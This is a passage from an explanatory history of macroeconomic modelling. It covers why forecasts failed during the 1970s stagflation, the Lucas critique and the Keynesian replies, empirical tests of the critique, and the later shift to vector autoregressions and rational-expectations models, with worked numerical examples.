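By mid-1975 the Wharton group had a larger version of its model that handled the inflation more realistically, and by the end of the decade the main models included energy and farm sectors. In his 1978 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Klein again recommended linking the models to input-output tables, so that higher oil prices would raise each industry's costs in proportion to the fuel it used.

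Oil also cannot explain the inflation of early 1973, which came before the embargo. The table shows the annualized percentage increase in several price indexes for each quarter, from official figures that Pierce and Enzler reproduce.

| Quarter | GNP deflator | Nonfarm business | Farm products | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, fourth | 3.3 | 2.8 | 23.2 | 7.9 |
| 1973, first | 6.0 | 4.3 | 50.5 | 12.1 |
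| 1973, second | 7.2 | 5.4 | 75.8 | 40.9 |
| 1973, third | 7.0 | 5.0 | 107.4 | 20.0 |
| 1973, fourth | 8.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 35.6 |

Besides the Soviet grain purchases, floods in the Midwest had destroyed part of the soybean crop, and the Peruvian anchovy catch had collapsed, which made animal feed scarce. A model with an oil sector but no farm sector would have missed these shocks.

The supply explanation does not easily explain why Gordon's price equation failed. The index it predicted excluded food and energy, so the direct effect of oil was not in the data, but the equation still predicted too much inflation. The error accumulated less when Gordon changed the measure of demand and made prices rise exactly in proportion to labour cost, but the revised equation was still off by 2.7 points. Part of the wage-price block was therefore unreliable for reasons that had little to do with missing fuel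 prices.

### Price controls and the floating dollar

President Nixon's wage and price controls partly explain why the predicted prices were too high. The Fed-MIT-Penn price equation fitted well until the third quarter of 1971, when the controls began, and then predicted prices that were too high. If the controls caused all of the later errors, as Pierce and Enzler assumed, they had lowered consumer prices by as much as 3.7 percent by early 1973 and by 2.5 percent at the end of that year.

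The controls ended in April 1974. A full catch-up in prices would then have added about 2.5 points to inflation, nearly as much as oil added in the simulation. This estimate assumes that the price equation correctly predicts what would have happened without controls, which is doubtful given Gordon's experience. Controls also cannot explain all of Gordon's error, because his test continued for more than two years after they ended.

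Price controls may have distorted the output figures too. Pierce and Enzler noted that firms could evade them by cancelling discounts or lowering quality, so buyers paid more than the official price. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing its dollar value by prices. If recorded prices were 2 percent too low in 1973 and correct in 1974, the official figures would have overstated inflation in 1974 by about 2 percentage points and understated growth by about the same amount. Some of the recorded stagflation may therefore have been a measurement error, though this could hardly account for 9 percent unemployment.

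Modellers had estimated their equations mostly on data from years when the dollar's exchange rate was fixed. After the fixed-rate system broke down, a weaker dollar made imports more expensive. It also raised food prices, because foreign buyers now competed with Americans for American crops. To forecast import prices, forecasters now had to predict the exchange rate as well, and they had almost no experience of how quickly firms would pass on a change.

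All these shocks came within about three years and overlapped with a severe recession. McNees thought this was the basic difficulty with the evidence. A modeller could list every relevant cause and still not have enough data to measure each one's effect separately.

### Changed behaviour

Lucas and other critics thought that people had changed how they formed expectations, so equations estimated in calmer years no longer applied. The estimates had certainly changed. Wachter found that adding data for 1969–71 sharply raised the coefficient on past prices in wage equations. Pierce and Enzler found the same, with the coefficient rising to about one, and nothing they tried after that brought it below 0.8.

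Stanley Fischer of MIT, who defended the Keynesian approach against Lucas, accepted that the Phillips curve had needed an allowance for expected inflation. Modellers added one to the Fed-MIT-Penn model in 1974. But even when Gordon forced his wage equation to pass on past inflation in full, its error after 1971 was two and a half to three times as large as its error within the original period.

A new coefficient also does not prove that people behaved differently, since the earlier estimates may have been wrong. Pierce and Enzler found that many versions of their wage equation fitted the data about equally well but implied different effects of a shock. The versions that fitted best made wages respond quickly and fully to prices, but the full model then became unstable, because a small error in any other equation soon grew into a large error in wages. Pierce and Enzler therefore chose a slower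 response, with an average delay of about five quarters, which fitted slightly worse. They also doubted that workers would treat an oil price rise as a sign of further inflation, since producers can form a cartel only once.

### Oil or money?

Klein, Eckstein and Gordon held that supply shocks had caused most of the stagflation. In Gordon's "triangle" model, inflation depends on its own past, on demand and on supply shocks such as oil and food. Alan Blinder of Princeton and the Federal Reserve economist Jeremy Rudd defended this account in 2008 and added the end of price controls to the causes of the 1974 peak. The supply-shock account explains why inflation rose so sharply in 1974 and fell within two years.

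Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian argued in *A Monetary Explanation of the Great Stagflation of the 1970s* (2000) that high oil prices were partly a result of inflation. Other industrial commodities had surged in price before oil did in 1973–74, which they saw as evidence that monetary expansion had already raised demand around the world. They also found little independent evidence that oil shocks had raised the GDP deflator, as opposed to consumer prices, and thought that such shocks might well lower it.

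In a later version, *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?*, they showed that monetary expansion followed by contraction could produce stagflation of a realistic size without any supply shock. The reason is that inflation responds slowly. Take the small Phillips curve from the section on wages and prices, with a coefficient of 1 on past inflation:

P(t) = 0.5 × [5.5 − U(t)] + P(t−1)

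A hypothetical economy starts with stable prices and 5.5 percent unemployment. If easy money holds unemployment at 3.5 percent for three years, inflation reaches 3 percent. If the central bank then tightens policy and unemployment rises to 6.5 percent, inflation falls only to 2.5 percent in the first year, leaving both inflation and unemployment higher than at the start.

In this equation, however, inflation falls as soon as unemployment goes above 5.5 percent. In 1974 inflation kept rising well into the recession. Longer delays could explain some of this, but a jump in food and fuel prices explains the timing more simply. Pierce and Enzler's simulations support this explanation, since in them oil raised consumer prices by the same amount in the first year whether or not the Fed supplied extra money. The monetary account is more persuasive about the rise in inflation before October 1973 and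 about how long high inflation lasted.

Later experience does not settle the matter. Oil prices surged in the 2000s without stagflation. According to *Oil Price Shocks, Monetary Policy and Stagflation*, a conference paper published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, one explanation is that people now trusted central banks to keep inflation low, so an oil shock raised the price level once but did not start lasting inflation. Defenders of the supply-shock account reply that the economy had also changed, so the same rise in oil prices did less damage than in the 1970s.

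The dispute affects how to interpret ex post simulations. If easy money helped to raise the price of oil, that price was not exogenous, and a modeller who enters the actual price is supplying part of the answer that the model's equations should have produced. Good results from such a simulation would exaggerate how well the model explains inflation.

### When the average moves

David Hendry and Michael Clements developed a more general theory of forecast failure. In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (2000), Hendry explains that most flaws in a model make its forecasts less precise but do not push them repeatedly in the same direction. The main cause of repeated errors in one direction is a location shift, a sudden change in a variable's average level.

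Suppose that inflation has averaged 3 percent, and that 80 percent of any gap from this average carries over to the next quarter:

P(t) = 0.6 + 0.8P(t−1)

If inflation is 3 percent, the equation correctly predicts 3 percent again. Now let the average move to 8 percent while the persistence stays at 0.8. The true relation becomes

P(t) = 1.6 + 0.8P(t−1)

Inflation rises to 4 percent in the first quarter and to about 5.95 percent in the fourth. A forecaster using the old equation predicts 3 percent for both, and so falls short by 1.0 point one quarter ahead and about 2.95 points four quarters ahead. In general the shortfall after h quarters is

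(1 − 0.8^h) × (8 − 3)

These errors do not shrink as inflation approaches its new average, because the old equation keeps predicting a return to 3 percent. The table compares two forecasts made four quarters earlier, one from the old equation and a naive one that assumes inflation will stay at its latest rate.

| Quarters after the shift | Actual inflation | Old equation | Shortfall | Naive forecast | Shortfall |
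|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.95 | 3.00 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| 8 | 7.16 | 4.21 | 2.95 | 5.95 | 1.21 |
| 12 | 7.66 | 4.70 | 2.95 | 7.16 | 0.50 |

Both forecasts miss the shift, but the naive one then catches up. The forecaster could do better than either by keeping the equation and adding 1.0 to its result each quarter, an adjustment known as an add factor. Wharton's mechanical rule, which averaged the last two errors, would soon produce the same adjustment.

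The theory also explains how a model could work for years without including the price of oil. Omitting a variable that fluctuates around a steady average causes only random errors. Once that average jumps, the average of everything that depends on the variable shifts too, and the model's errors are all in the same direction.

The record of the 1970s partly fits this pattern. Forecasters repeatedly underestimated inflation, by more at longer horizons. The naive rule, which repeats the last figure, was less biased but had larger errors on average, because it lags both rises and falls, and inflation fell in 1975 and 1976. The theory also does not identify what moved average inflation. Oil, money and changed expectations are all possible causes.

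Hendry thinks economists should not judge a model's value for policy by its forecasts. In one experiment he generated artificial data from two equations and reversed the sign of most of their coefficients halfway through, while keeping the averages the same. Policy would have had quite different effects afterwards, but standard tests detected the change in fewer than a quarter of 1,000 trials. A model can therefore forecast acceptably when its coefficients are wrong for policy, and bad forecasts do not prove that they are wrong.

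Hendry therefore thinks that the forecasts made after the oil crises did not justify abandoning Keynesian models. He compares the models' failure to that of Apollo 13, which did not reach the Moon as predicted because an oxygen cylinder exploded, though nobody concluded that Newton's laws were wrong. The comparison is fair for the price of oil, which no model of the American economy could have been expected to predict. It is less convincing for Gordon's price equation and Fair's wage equation, which performed badly even with the actual values of their inputs.

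## The Lucas critique and the Keynesian replies

Hendry defended the models by separating forecasting from policy advice, a distinction Lucas had earlier used to attack them. Lucas's argument, which economists call the Lucas critique, was that a model could forecast well and still be worthless for choosing a policy, because a new policy changes the behaviour that the model's coefficients describe.

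Lucas's paper appeared in 1976, but he first presented it at a conference in Rochester on 20 April 1973, six months before the oil embargo. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) reports that Karl Brunner, the conference's organiser, had asked him for a survey of the evidence on the Phillips curve.

### From decisions to coefficients

Lucas called his argument "a single syllogism". A model's equations summarise people's decisions, such as how much households spend, how many machines firms buy and what pay workers accept. These decisions depend partly on what people expect to happen to their income, taxes and prices, and those expectations depend on how the government usually behaves. If the government starts to behave differently, people will eventually decide differently, and coefficients estimated under the old policy will no longer describe their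 decisions.

To compare two policies with a model, an economist changes the exogenous variables and keeps the coefficients fixed. Lucas thought such comparisons gave "no useful information" about what the policies would do, however well the model fitted the past.

The argument does not require perfect foresight, because coefficients will shift even if people notice a new policy slowly and imperfectly. Lucas assumed rational expectations in his examples, and Goutsmedt and colleagues think this led many economists to equate the assumption with the critique. Lucas thought that economists could predict people's responses only when a government followed a settled rule that the public understood. Economists could then estimate how the coefficients vary with the rule. He doubted that any model, present or future, could predict the effects of one-off, unannounced measures.

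Lucas accepted that the models forecast well, writing in 1973 of the "unquestioned success of the forecasters", and he expected further improvement. He thought the forecasters succeeded because they kept altering their models. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated equations that had become inaccurate, and used add factors.

Lucas compared this practice with a method proposed by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which every coefficient takes a small random step each period. Suppose a typical step is 0.02 a quarter. Independent steps accumulate with the square root of time, so a coefficient that starts at 0.5 has typically moved by 0.02 after one quarter and by 0.2 after a hundred. This drift hardly affects a forecast of the next quarter if the model is updated afterwards, but a 25-year policy simulation that keeps the original coefficient may be badly wrong.

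### Earlier versions of the argument

Econometricians had known about the problem since the 1930s. In 1938 Ragnar Frisch and other critics doubted that Tinbergen's equations for the League of Nations were autonomous, meaning that they would still hold if other parts of the economy changed. Frisch said that economists could simulate policies only with autonomous equations.

In 1944 Haavelmo gave the example of a driver who could measure precisely how a car's speed on a flat, dry road depends on the pressure on the throttle. The relation would break down as soon as some part of the engine changed, and the driver would learn nothing from it about how the engine works.

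Marschak in 1953 and Tinbergen in 1956 both discussed policies that change the structure of the economy, but thought they were uncommon. Lucas cited them, and said that nearly everything in his paper was already implicit in the work of Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight. His new and contentious claim was that a change in policy normally shifts a model's coefficients. He supported it with three cases, each from a part of the models that economists thought they understood fairly well.

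### Consumption

In the first case, households base their spending on permanent income, the constant income worth as much as the income they expect to receive. They can't tell how much of a pay rise will last, so they estimate this from experience.

Suppose households value a dollar next year at 95 cents today and spend 90 percent of their permanent income. In the past, a one-dollar rise in this year's income has been followed, on average, by an extra 40 cents a year in later years. Such a rise therefore increases permanent income by 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43 dollars, of which households spend about 39 cents. An economist with enough data will correctly estimate this coefficient of 0.39.

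Suppose the government now announces a permanent tax cut of $100 a year. Households know the cut will last, so they immediately spend $90 more a year. The fitted equation predicts $39 in the first year, $59 in the second and $72 in the third, and approaches $90 only slowly. If the government instead announces a one-year cut, permanent income rises by only $5 and households spend $4.50 more that year, but the equation again predicts $39. The estimated coefficient is right for ordinary changes in income, but far too low for the permanent tax cut and far too high for the temporary one.

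Lucas gave the temporary income tax surcharge as an example of a policy that shifts a coefficient immediately, and credited Eisner with making the point earlier. Taylor (2013), in *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, applied the same reasoning to the tax rebates that the US government paid out in 2008. In data from January 2000 to October 2008, he found that consumption rose by about 21 cents for each extra dollar of ordinary after-tax income, but by only 5 cents for each dollar of rebate. When he allowed for the price of oil, the figures were 19 and 8 cents. Both gaps are in the direction Lucas would have expected, but the rebates were a single episode, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 or 6 cents, so the second gap could easily be due to chance.

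### The investment tax credit

From 1962 the US government gave firms a tax credit for buying equipment. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated its effect, using a model in which investment depends on the annual cost of using a machine. They treated every tax change as permanent. Lucas objected that governments wanted to use the credit as a temporary stimulus, to make firms bring purchases forward.

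Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15 percent of its value in a year, the firm's cost of capital is 14 percent, and the credit is 10 percent. Using the machine for a year costs the firm the purchase price plus 14 percent, minus what the machine is worth at the end of the year. Without the credit, that is $114 − $85 = $29.

With a permanent credit, the firm pays $90. A year later other firms can also buy new machines for $90, so its used machine is worth 0.85 × $90 = $76.50. The yearly cost is $102.60 − $76.50 = $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If the credit is about to expire, the used machine will be worth $85, and the yearly cost falls to $17.60.

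Firms' expectations also matter in years without a credit, because a firm that thinks the credit will return next year has good reason to wait. Any machine it buys now will lose value when new ones become cheaper. The table compares three patterns and leaves out the tax on profits, which does not affect the ratios.

| What firms expect | Yearly cost when there is no credit | Yearly cost when there is a credit | Saving |
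|---|---|---|---|
| A credit is very unlikely, but permanent once introduced | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| A credit lasts one year and returns after five years on average | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| A credit lasts one year and returns the year after next | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model, extra investment is proportional to the saving, so introducing the credit has about 4.5 times as much effect in the second pattern as in the first, and about 7 times as much in the third. Hall and Jorgenson had assumed the first pattern.

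These ratios depend on Lucas's assumption that firms adjust fully within a year, and he thought a more realistic delay would probably lower the figure of 4.5 somewhat. He also did not claim to know the true effect of the 1962 credit, because it was new and nobody could say what firms had expected the government to do with it.

### The Phillips curve

For the third case, take an economy in which unemployment is 5 percent unless inflation surprises people:

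inflation = expected inflation + (5 − unemployment)

In the past, half of any inflation has carried over to the next year. People know this, so they expect half of last year's rate. An economist who cannot observe their expectations fits this curve to the data:

inflation = 0.5 × last inflation + (5 − unemployment)

The curve fits well, but it wrongly implies that the government can keep unemployment at 3 percent indefinitely by holding inflation at 4 percent. The curve gives 4 = 2 + 5 − unemployment, so unemployment is 3 percent. Once people expect 4 percent inflation, however, the first equation gives 4 = 4 + 5 − unemployment, and unemployment returns to 5 percent.

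The table shows one way this could happen. The government starts from stable prices and raises inflation to 4 percent. People use their old rule for two years and then revise it.

| Year | Actual inflation | Expected inflation | Actual unemployment | Unemployment according to the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

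For two years the fitted curve is exactly right, so the government has good reason to trust it. Lucas thought something like this had happened in the late 1960s. He wrote that the estimated Phillips curves had roughly predicted the start of the inflation but missed the unfavourable shift that followed.

The example also shows why Lucas dismissed the usual tests of the natural-rate hypothesis. It has no lasting trade-off, and the weight on past inflation is 0.5 only because inflation has been that persistent. Thomas Sargent had made this point in a short note in 1971, and Lucas credited both that note and an earlier paper of his own.

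Benjamin Friedman of Harvard later found a gap in Lucas's explanation of booms, in which sellers produce more because they mistake general inflation for a rise in their own prices. If a cobbler learns that leather has become more expensive before he learns that shoes have, he will think shoemaking has become less profitable and produce less. The explanation works only if people usually learn the prices of what they sell before the prices of what they buy, and nobody had shown that they do. This weakens Lucas's account of booms, but the critique depends only on the more general claim that wages and prices depend on expected inflation.

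### The "decisive test"

In June 1978 the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston held a conference on inflation and unemployment in Edgartown, Massachusetts. Lucas later said that attending it was like being "in the enemy camp", a remark quoted in Goutsmedt's (2017) study of the meeting, *Stagflation and the crossroad in macroeconomics*. Lucas and Sargent gave a paper there in a very different tone from that of 1973. They wrote that the predictions of Keynesian doctrine had been "wildly incorrect" and that the models had failed a "decisive test" in the 1970s.

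According to Lucas and Sargent, the models of the late 1960s predicted that the United States could combine 4 percent inflation with 4 percent unemployment. Monetary and fiscal policy in the 1970s was inflationary on average, so the models implied that the decade would have the lowest average unemployment since the 1940s. Instead, it had the highest since the 1930s.

Lucas and Sargent were right about unemployment, which averaged about 6.3 percent from 1970 to 1977, compared with less than 5 percent in each of the two previous decades. They gave less support for their claims about the models. When Friedman objected to their language, they replied that they meant a "well-documented historical event", but they cited no document. Mean Squared Errors' blog post *What did Lucas and Sargent mean* (2015) asks what the event was. They also described the prediction differently in the paper, as 4 percent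 unemployment in models of the late 1960s, and in the reply, as less than 4 percent in models of 1970.

Builders of several major models had published long-run trade-offs, and Lucas cited examples from three of them in 1973. It is less clear how many economists believed in a stable trade-off. Goutsmedt cites the historian James Forder, who argues that the belief was not well established in the 1960s and that economists mostly attributed it to the period in retrospect, to criticise its policies.

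Lucas and Sargent granted that no Keynesian model had recommended the erratic course of American policy. But other economists blamed the models for the inflation. William Poole told the same conference that belief in a stable trade-off had much to do with the excessively expansionary policies since 1965.

The evidence for this stronger claim is mixed. In a comment on work by Christina and David Romer, Sargent reports their view that the Federal Reserve had accepted the natural-rate hypothesis by 1970 but estimated the rate badly. The Romers also think that earlier faith in the trade-off contributed to the mistakes. In the earlier example with a natural rate of 5.5 percent, a central bank that believes the rate is 4 percent and aims for it will raise inflation by 0.75 points every year, even if it agrees entirely with Lucas that there is no lasting trade-off.

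Lucas and Sargent do not mention oil in their argument, but higher oil prices would raise inflation and unemployment together even if the trade-off between them were real and every coefficient stayed the same. Pierce and Enzler had simulated such a case four years earlier. High unemployment in 1975 therefore cannot show that expectations had shifted and was not a decisive test.

The years before the oil shock provide better evidence against the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, because both had risen by 1971. The Phillips curves of the 1960s were clearly too optimistic, but that does not prove that expectations had changed, since the original estimates may have been wrong from the start.

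Lucas and Sargent also said that statistical tests always found large shifts in the models' coefficients, and cited a 1974 study of the Fed-MIT-Penn and Michigan models as an example. Unstable coefficients are a serious problem for any model, but they support the critique only if they move when policy changes and in the direction the new policy implies. Leaving out the price of oil could also make coefficients unstable.

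### What the Keynesians accepted and what they disputed

Hardly any of the model-builders rejected the logic of Lucas's critique. Modigliani said he had "no objection of principle" to the idea that policy can change the structure of the economy, although he expected it to be very hard to model. He objected to the assumptions Lucas's followers made about what people know. He thought people would respond much more to an announced tax cut than to news about the growth of the money supply, because few of them know what money growth means. Goutsmedt and colleagues take these remarks from an interview published in 1984. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud similarly thought people pay attention to a policy change only if it affects them directly, and that Lucas's small examples showed "no more than a possibility".

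Klein accepted that expectations mattered but disliked the proposed remedy. A modeller who assumes rational expectations uses the model to work out what people expect, then uses those expectations to estimate the model. Klein called this eating one's own tail, because the modeller used the same data for both steps and nobody checked whether the assumption was true. He wanted new information on how people actually form expectations, such as the psychologist George Katona had collected for years.

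James Tobin of Yale doubted that mistaken expectations could explain long periods of unemployment. He wrote that workers and employers may confuse general inflation with a change in their own prices, but only until they learn better, and unemployment in the 1970s had lasted for years. Lucas and Sargent answered that a brief surprise can have lasting effects, for instance because firms find it costly to change their capital and workforce quickly. This is a fair answer in principle, and many Keynesian models also relied on slow adjustment.

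Friedman defended the models' theoretical record by reading out a passage from Klein's 1950 book that describes firms maximising profits and households maximising satisfaction. He also pointed out that unemployment had fallen from 9 to 6 percent in three years in the United States but had not fallen in Europe, where governments had followed very different fiscal policies. Lucas and Sargent replied that none of this bore on whether the models could be trusted to evaluate policy. They were right about the first point, because an equation derived from optimising behaviour is still exposed to the critique if it treats expectations as a fixed average of past values.

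In *Summary and Evaluation*, which closed the conference, Solow listed Lucas and Sargent's harshest phrases and said they reminded him of the vocabulary of Spiro Agnew, Nixon's vice-president. He gave the standard models a B, and sometimes a B minus for their wage equations. He also noted that if Lucas and Sargent were right, the monetarist model at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis was as invalid as DRI's. The critique does apply to any equation with fixed coefficients, whatever theory it comes from.

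But he credited them with the important point that what looks like a change in structure may be the economy reacting to its own past. He thought people's attitude to inflation might have changed in this way between the 1960s and the 1970s. As a sign of this, he mentioned that the financial press now treated news of fast money growth as deflationary, presumably because investors expected the Fed to tighten policy in response.

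Solow still preferred to explain the decade by food, oil and other materials and the fall of the dollar. He warned that the success of the revised models was "not very good news", because economists can almost always repair a model after the event. Equitable Growth's later *Must-Read* is less cautious, holding that Solow was right about supply shocks and that, with minor changes, the models did not miss badly again until after 2009. That is too generous, since forecasters again greatly underestimated inflation in 1978–80.

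Younger Keynesians complained mainly about the lack of evidence. Blinder said in an interview that "the empirical case is yet to be made." He accepted that the critique was correct, but saw it as one of many problems that applied economists live with, such as errors that violate the assumptions of least squares. He thought economists should ask in each case how much it mattered.

Fischer made the same complaint in print, and Lucas wrote to him in November 1981 that there was a "mountain of evidence". Fischer replied that these were "examples, not empirical demonstrations". In a later letter Lucas separated two questions that people often confused: whether shifting coefficients made the standard models seriously unreliable for policy, and whether such shifts had caused most of the forecast errors of the 1970s. Fischer said of the second that he knew of nobody who had connected the bad forecasts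 to the critique. Eckstein, after further tests with the DRI model, concluded in 1983 that policy changes had been a minor source of forecast error. Goutsmedt and colleagues found the letters in Lucas's papers at Duke University.

### Did the coefficients move when policy did?

Lucas had offered some indirect evidence in 1973. If sellers confuse general inflation with changes in their own prices, they should do so less in countries where general inflation is volatile. He compared 18 countries and found that a rise in total spending had a large initial effect on output in the United States. In Argentina, where spending had been far more volatile, it raised prices and had almost no effect on output. This supports the idea that the same policy has different effects in different settings. However, the evidence depends heavily on one or two extreme cases and does not show how quickly coefficients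 change within a single country.

Blinder argued that if the United States government had switched to a more inflationary policy and people had noticed, the weights on past inflation in the Phillips curve should have changed. In a version of the test published in 1988, he estimated several simple equations that predicted inflation from its own past between 1955 and 1987. Using a standard test, he found no significant change in the weights.

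This result counts against the critique as an explanation of stagflation, but not against its logic. If the pattern of inflation had not changed, people had no reason to forecast it differently, and Lucas's argument would imply stable coefficients. The result is hard to reconcile with the sharp rise in Wachter's estimates, though his equations explained wages rather than prices.

Robert Gordon and Stephen King designed a more careful test in 1982. Before looking for a break in the inflation equation, they checked whether policy had changed. They estimated how the Federal Reserve had adjusted money growth to economic conditions from 1954 to 1980 and found a break at the start of 1967. The inflation equation for the same years had no break, so they saw no reason to expect its coefficients to shift if the Fed now tried to reduce inflation. They estimated that lowering inflation by one percentage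 point would mean losing 4.3 percent of a year's output.

In October 1979, two months after Paul Volcker became chairman, the Fed tightened policy and announced that it was beginning to target the money supply. This was close to an ideal test of the Lucas critique because the change was large, public and deliberate. If people believed the Fed and expected lower inflation, wage and price growth should have slowed with little loss of output, and the old models' coefficients should have stopped fitting the data.

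In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* (1984), Olivier Blanchard examined two existing equations, the Phillips curve from the DRI model and the Fed-MIT-Penn equation that explained long-term interest rates from short-term ones. He estimated each on data up to 1978 and then added later years one at a time. The coefficients of the Phillips curve hardly changed, and he found little evidence that Volcker's new policy had affected it directly, at least until 1982. The interest-rate equation did change, in a way that suggested investors had revised their expectations.

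Blanchard's two results make sense because bond traders watch the Fed every day and lose money if they misjudge it, whereas many workers had pay contracts lasting several years. The critique may therefore matter much more for some equations than for others, as Blinder had suggested. Blanchard pointed out that the Phillips curve might also have been stable because expectations had never been very important for inflation.

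John Taylor ran a similar test in the same year and did find a shift in the Phillips curve, but he put little trust in the result because his sample was so small. George Perry, Eckstein and Benjamin Friedman each found that the loss of output per point of lower inflation during the disinflation was about the same as economists had estimated in the late 1970s. This was probably the most favourable result for the model-builders. Equations estimated before the change in policy had roughly predicted the loss of output, which Lucas had said they could not be relied on to do.

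The economist Bennett McCallum objected that the critique applies only if people believe in the new policy. After ten years of recurring inflation, they may have doubted that the Fed would persist, and so kept their old expectations. This is plausible and would explain why the recession was so severe. But it makes the critique very hard to test, because anyone can explain a stable coefficient by saying the public was sceptical. A proper test would need a separate measure of what people believed.

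The tests can also easily miss even large changes in coefficients, as Hendry's experiment with artificial data showed. Neither Blinder nor Gordon and King found a break, so their results are only moderate evidence that there was none. Their tests also covered only the Phillips curve, while Lucas's argument extended to consumption and investment.

In 1995, Neil Ericsson and John Irons collected the articles that cited Lucas's paper and looked for those that had tested its claim. Hendry cites their review as part of the growing evidence that the critique has had little effect in practice, though his own experiment is a reason to treat such evidence with care.

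He also suggests why coefficients might stay the same. People who know that the economy sometimes changes without warning cannot work out the best forecast. They may do better with a simple rule that recovers quickly after a change, such as expecting last year's inflation to continue. Such a rule does not depend on government policy. In the Phillips curve example, people who followed it would always put a weight of 1 on last year's inflation. The economist would estimate that weight correctly, and the fitted curve would not have predicted 3 percent unemployment.

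## The models that replaced them in research, and how well those forecast

Economists who accepted the criticism of the large models disagreed about what to build instead. Christopher Sims wanted to assume less, because he thought much of the theory in the old equations was guesswork. Lucas, Sargent and their followers wanted more theory, starting from what households and firms are trying to achieve. For a long time only Sims's kind of model could compete with the old ones at forecasting.

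### Vector autoregressions

A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each variable in a small group from recent values of every variable in the group. For unemployment U and a short-term interest rate R, both in percent, it might be

U(t) = 0.6 + 0.8U(t−1) + 0.1R(t−1) + a(t)

R(t) = 1.6 − 0.2U(t−1) + 0.9R(t−1) + b(t)

where a(t) and b(t) are errors. If unemployment was 6.5 percent last quarter and the interest rate was 5 percent, the VAR predicts 6.3 and 4.8 percent for this quarter. The forecaster puts these numbers back into the equations to get next quarter's forecast, and never has to guess an exogenous variable because there are none.

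Both equations contain the same variables, so nobody has to argue that interest rates affect one decision but not another. Only past values appear on the right-hand side, so ordinary least squares avoids the bias that Haavelmo found. The economist still chooses which variables and how many past quarters to include, but anyone can see those choices and try others.

The drawback is the number of coefficients. Stock and Watson point out in *Vector Autoregressions* (2001) that a VAR with nine variables and four past quarters of each has 37 coefficients per equation and 333 in total, too many to estimate reliably from the available data. Robert Litterman, who worked with Sims in Minneapolis, started from the guess that each variable will stay at its latest value, and moved the coefficients away from that guess only where the evidence was strong. This also restricts the model, but without assuming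 anything about how households behave.

Sims estimated a six-variable VAR in his 1980 paper and used it to test the ideas of both schools. The tests rejected the view that monetary shocks explain nearly all the ups and downs in output, as well as an assumption that modellers routinely built into their Phillips-curve wage equations.

A VAR cannot show what a policy does unless the economist adds a theory. Suppose that whenever the interest rate was 1 point higher than the two-variable VAR predicted, unemployment was 0.2 points lower than predicted in the same quarter. Perhaps the Federal Reserve saw unemployment falling and raised the rate. If so, a 1-point rise made for some other reason leaves unemployment unchanged this quarter and raises it by 0.1 points next quarter. But perhaps the higher rate itself lowered unemployment at once. In that case, the same rise lowers unemployment by 0.2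 points this quarter and leaves it 0.06 points lower next quarter than it would otherwise have been (0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.1 = −0.06). The second explanation is implausible, but the data cannot exclude it, because both explanations give the same forecasts.

Stock and Watson estimated a VAR for American inflation, unemployment and the Fed's interest rate, and found that the estimated effect of a surprise rate rise of 1 point depended heavily on how they assumed the Fed sets rates. If they assumed that it reacts to the past year's inflation and unemployment, the rise added about 0.2 points to unemployment, mostly in the third year, and eventually took about 0.3 points off inflation. If they assumed that it reacts to forecasts for the year ahead, unemployment rose by 0.5 points within a year and inflation ended up 0.5 points lower. The VAR solved Sims's identification problem for forecasting, but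 estimating the effects of policy still required identifying assumptions.

### Why only unexpected money matters

Lucas, Sargent and Robert Barro assumed that prices and wages adjust at once to everything people know. In their equilibrium models, unemployment depends on the growth of the money supply, M, only if that growth is a surprise:

U(t) = 5.5 − 0.5 × [M(t) − expected M(t)] + e(t)

If everybody expects the money supply to grow by 6 percent instead of 4, firms raise their prices by an extra 2 percent and workers get an extra 2 percent in pay. Nobody is better off, so output doesn't rise. If the money supply grows by 6 percent when people expected 4, sellers mistake some of the general rise in prices for stronger demand and produce more, and unemployment falls by 1 percentage point until they notice the mistake.

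In 1975, Sargent and Neil Wallace concluded that if a central bank always adds 2 points to money growth in a recession, people learn to expect it and the policy has no effect on unemployment. The bank could affect unemployment only by departing from its own rule, which it could not do systematically.

Barro tested the theory in 1977 by estimating an equation that predicted money growth from information available at the time. He treated the prediction as expected money growth and the error as the surprise. Surprises over about three years helped explain unemployment, while expected money growth did not. But Frederic Mishkin, who allowed for longer delays, found in 1982 that expected money growth mattered too. Tobin's doubt that such confusion could last for years was also persuasive, because the government published money and price figures within weeks. Partly for these reasons, economists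 gradually lost interest in monetary surprises, but they kept assuming rational expectations and deriving equations from people's choices.

### One consumption equation

Consumption shows most simply what this practice changes. The old equations tied spending to current income. The new ones start from a household that wants to spread its spending over its life in the best way. If C is the logarithm of consumption times 100, so that a difference of 1 is about 1 percent, and r is the interest rate minus expected inflation, the household's choice satisfies an equation such as

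C(t) = expected C(t+1) − 0.5 × [r(t) − 2]

At an interest rate of 2 percent, the household plans to spend the same next year as this year. At 4 percent, it spends 1 percent less this year because saving earns more. Current income matters only because total spending cannot exceed total resources, so income this year counts no more than income expected later.

Suppose a household plans over two years, wants to spend the same amount in each, and earns no interest. The table compares how its spending this year responds to changes in income with the response in the small model, whose consumption equation has a coefficient of 0.5 on current income.

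| Change in income | Old equation | Household that plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 more this year only | +5 | +5 |
| 10 more in both years | +5 | +10 |
| 10 more next year only | 0 | +5 |

The old equation is right in the first case by coincidence and wrong in the other two.

Fair (2009) argues in *Has Macro Progressed?* that the old models did have such theory, as Benjamin Friedman had argued in 1978. Nearly half of Klein's 1950 book deals with households and firms that plan over time. But the old modellers used the theory only to choose their variables, and relied on the data for the rest. In the newer models, the economist estimates the household's preferences, such as the 0.5 above, and everything else follows from them.

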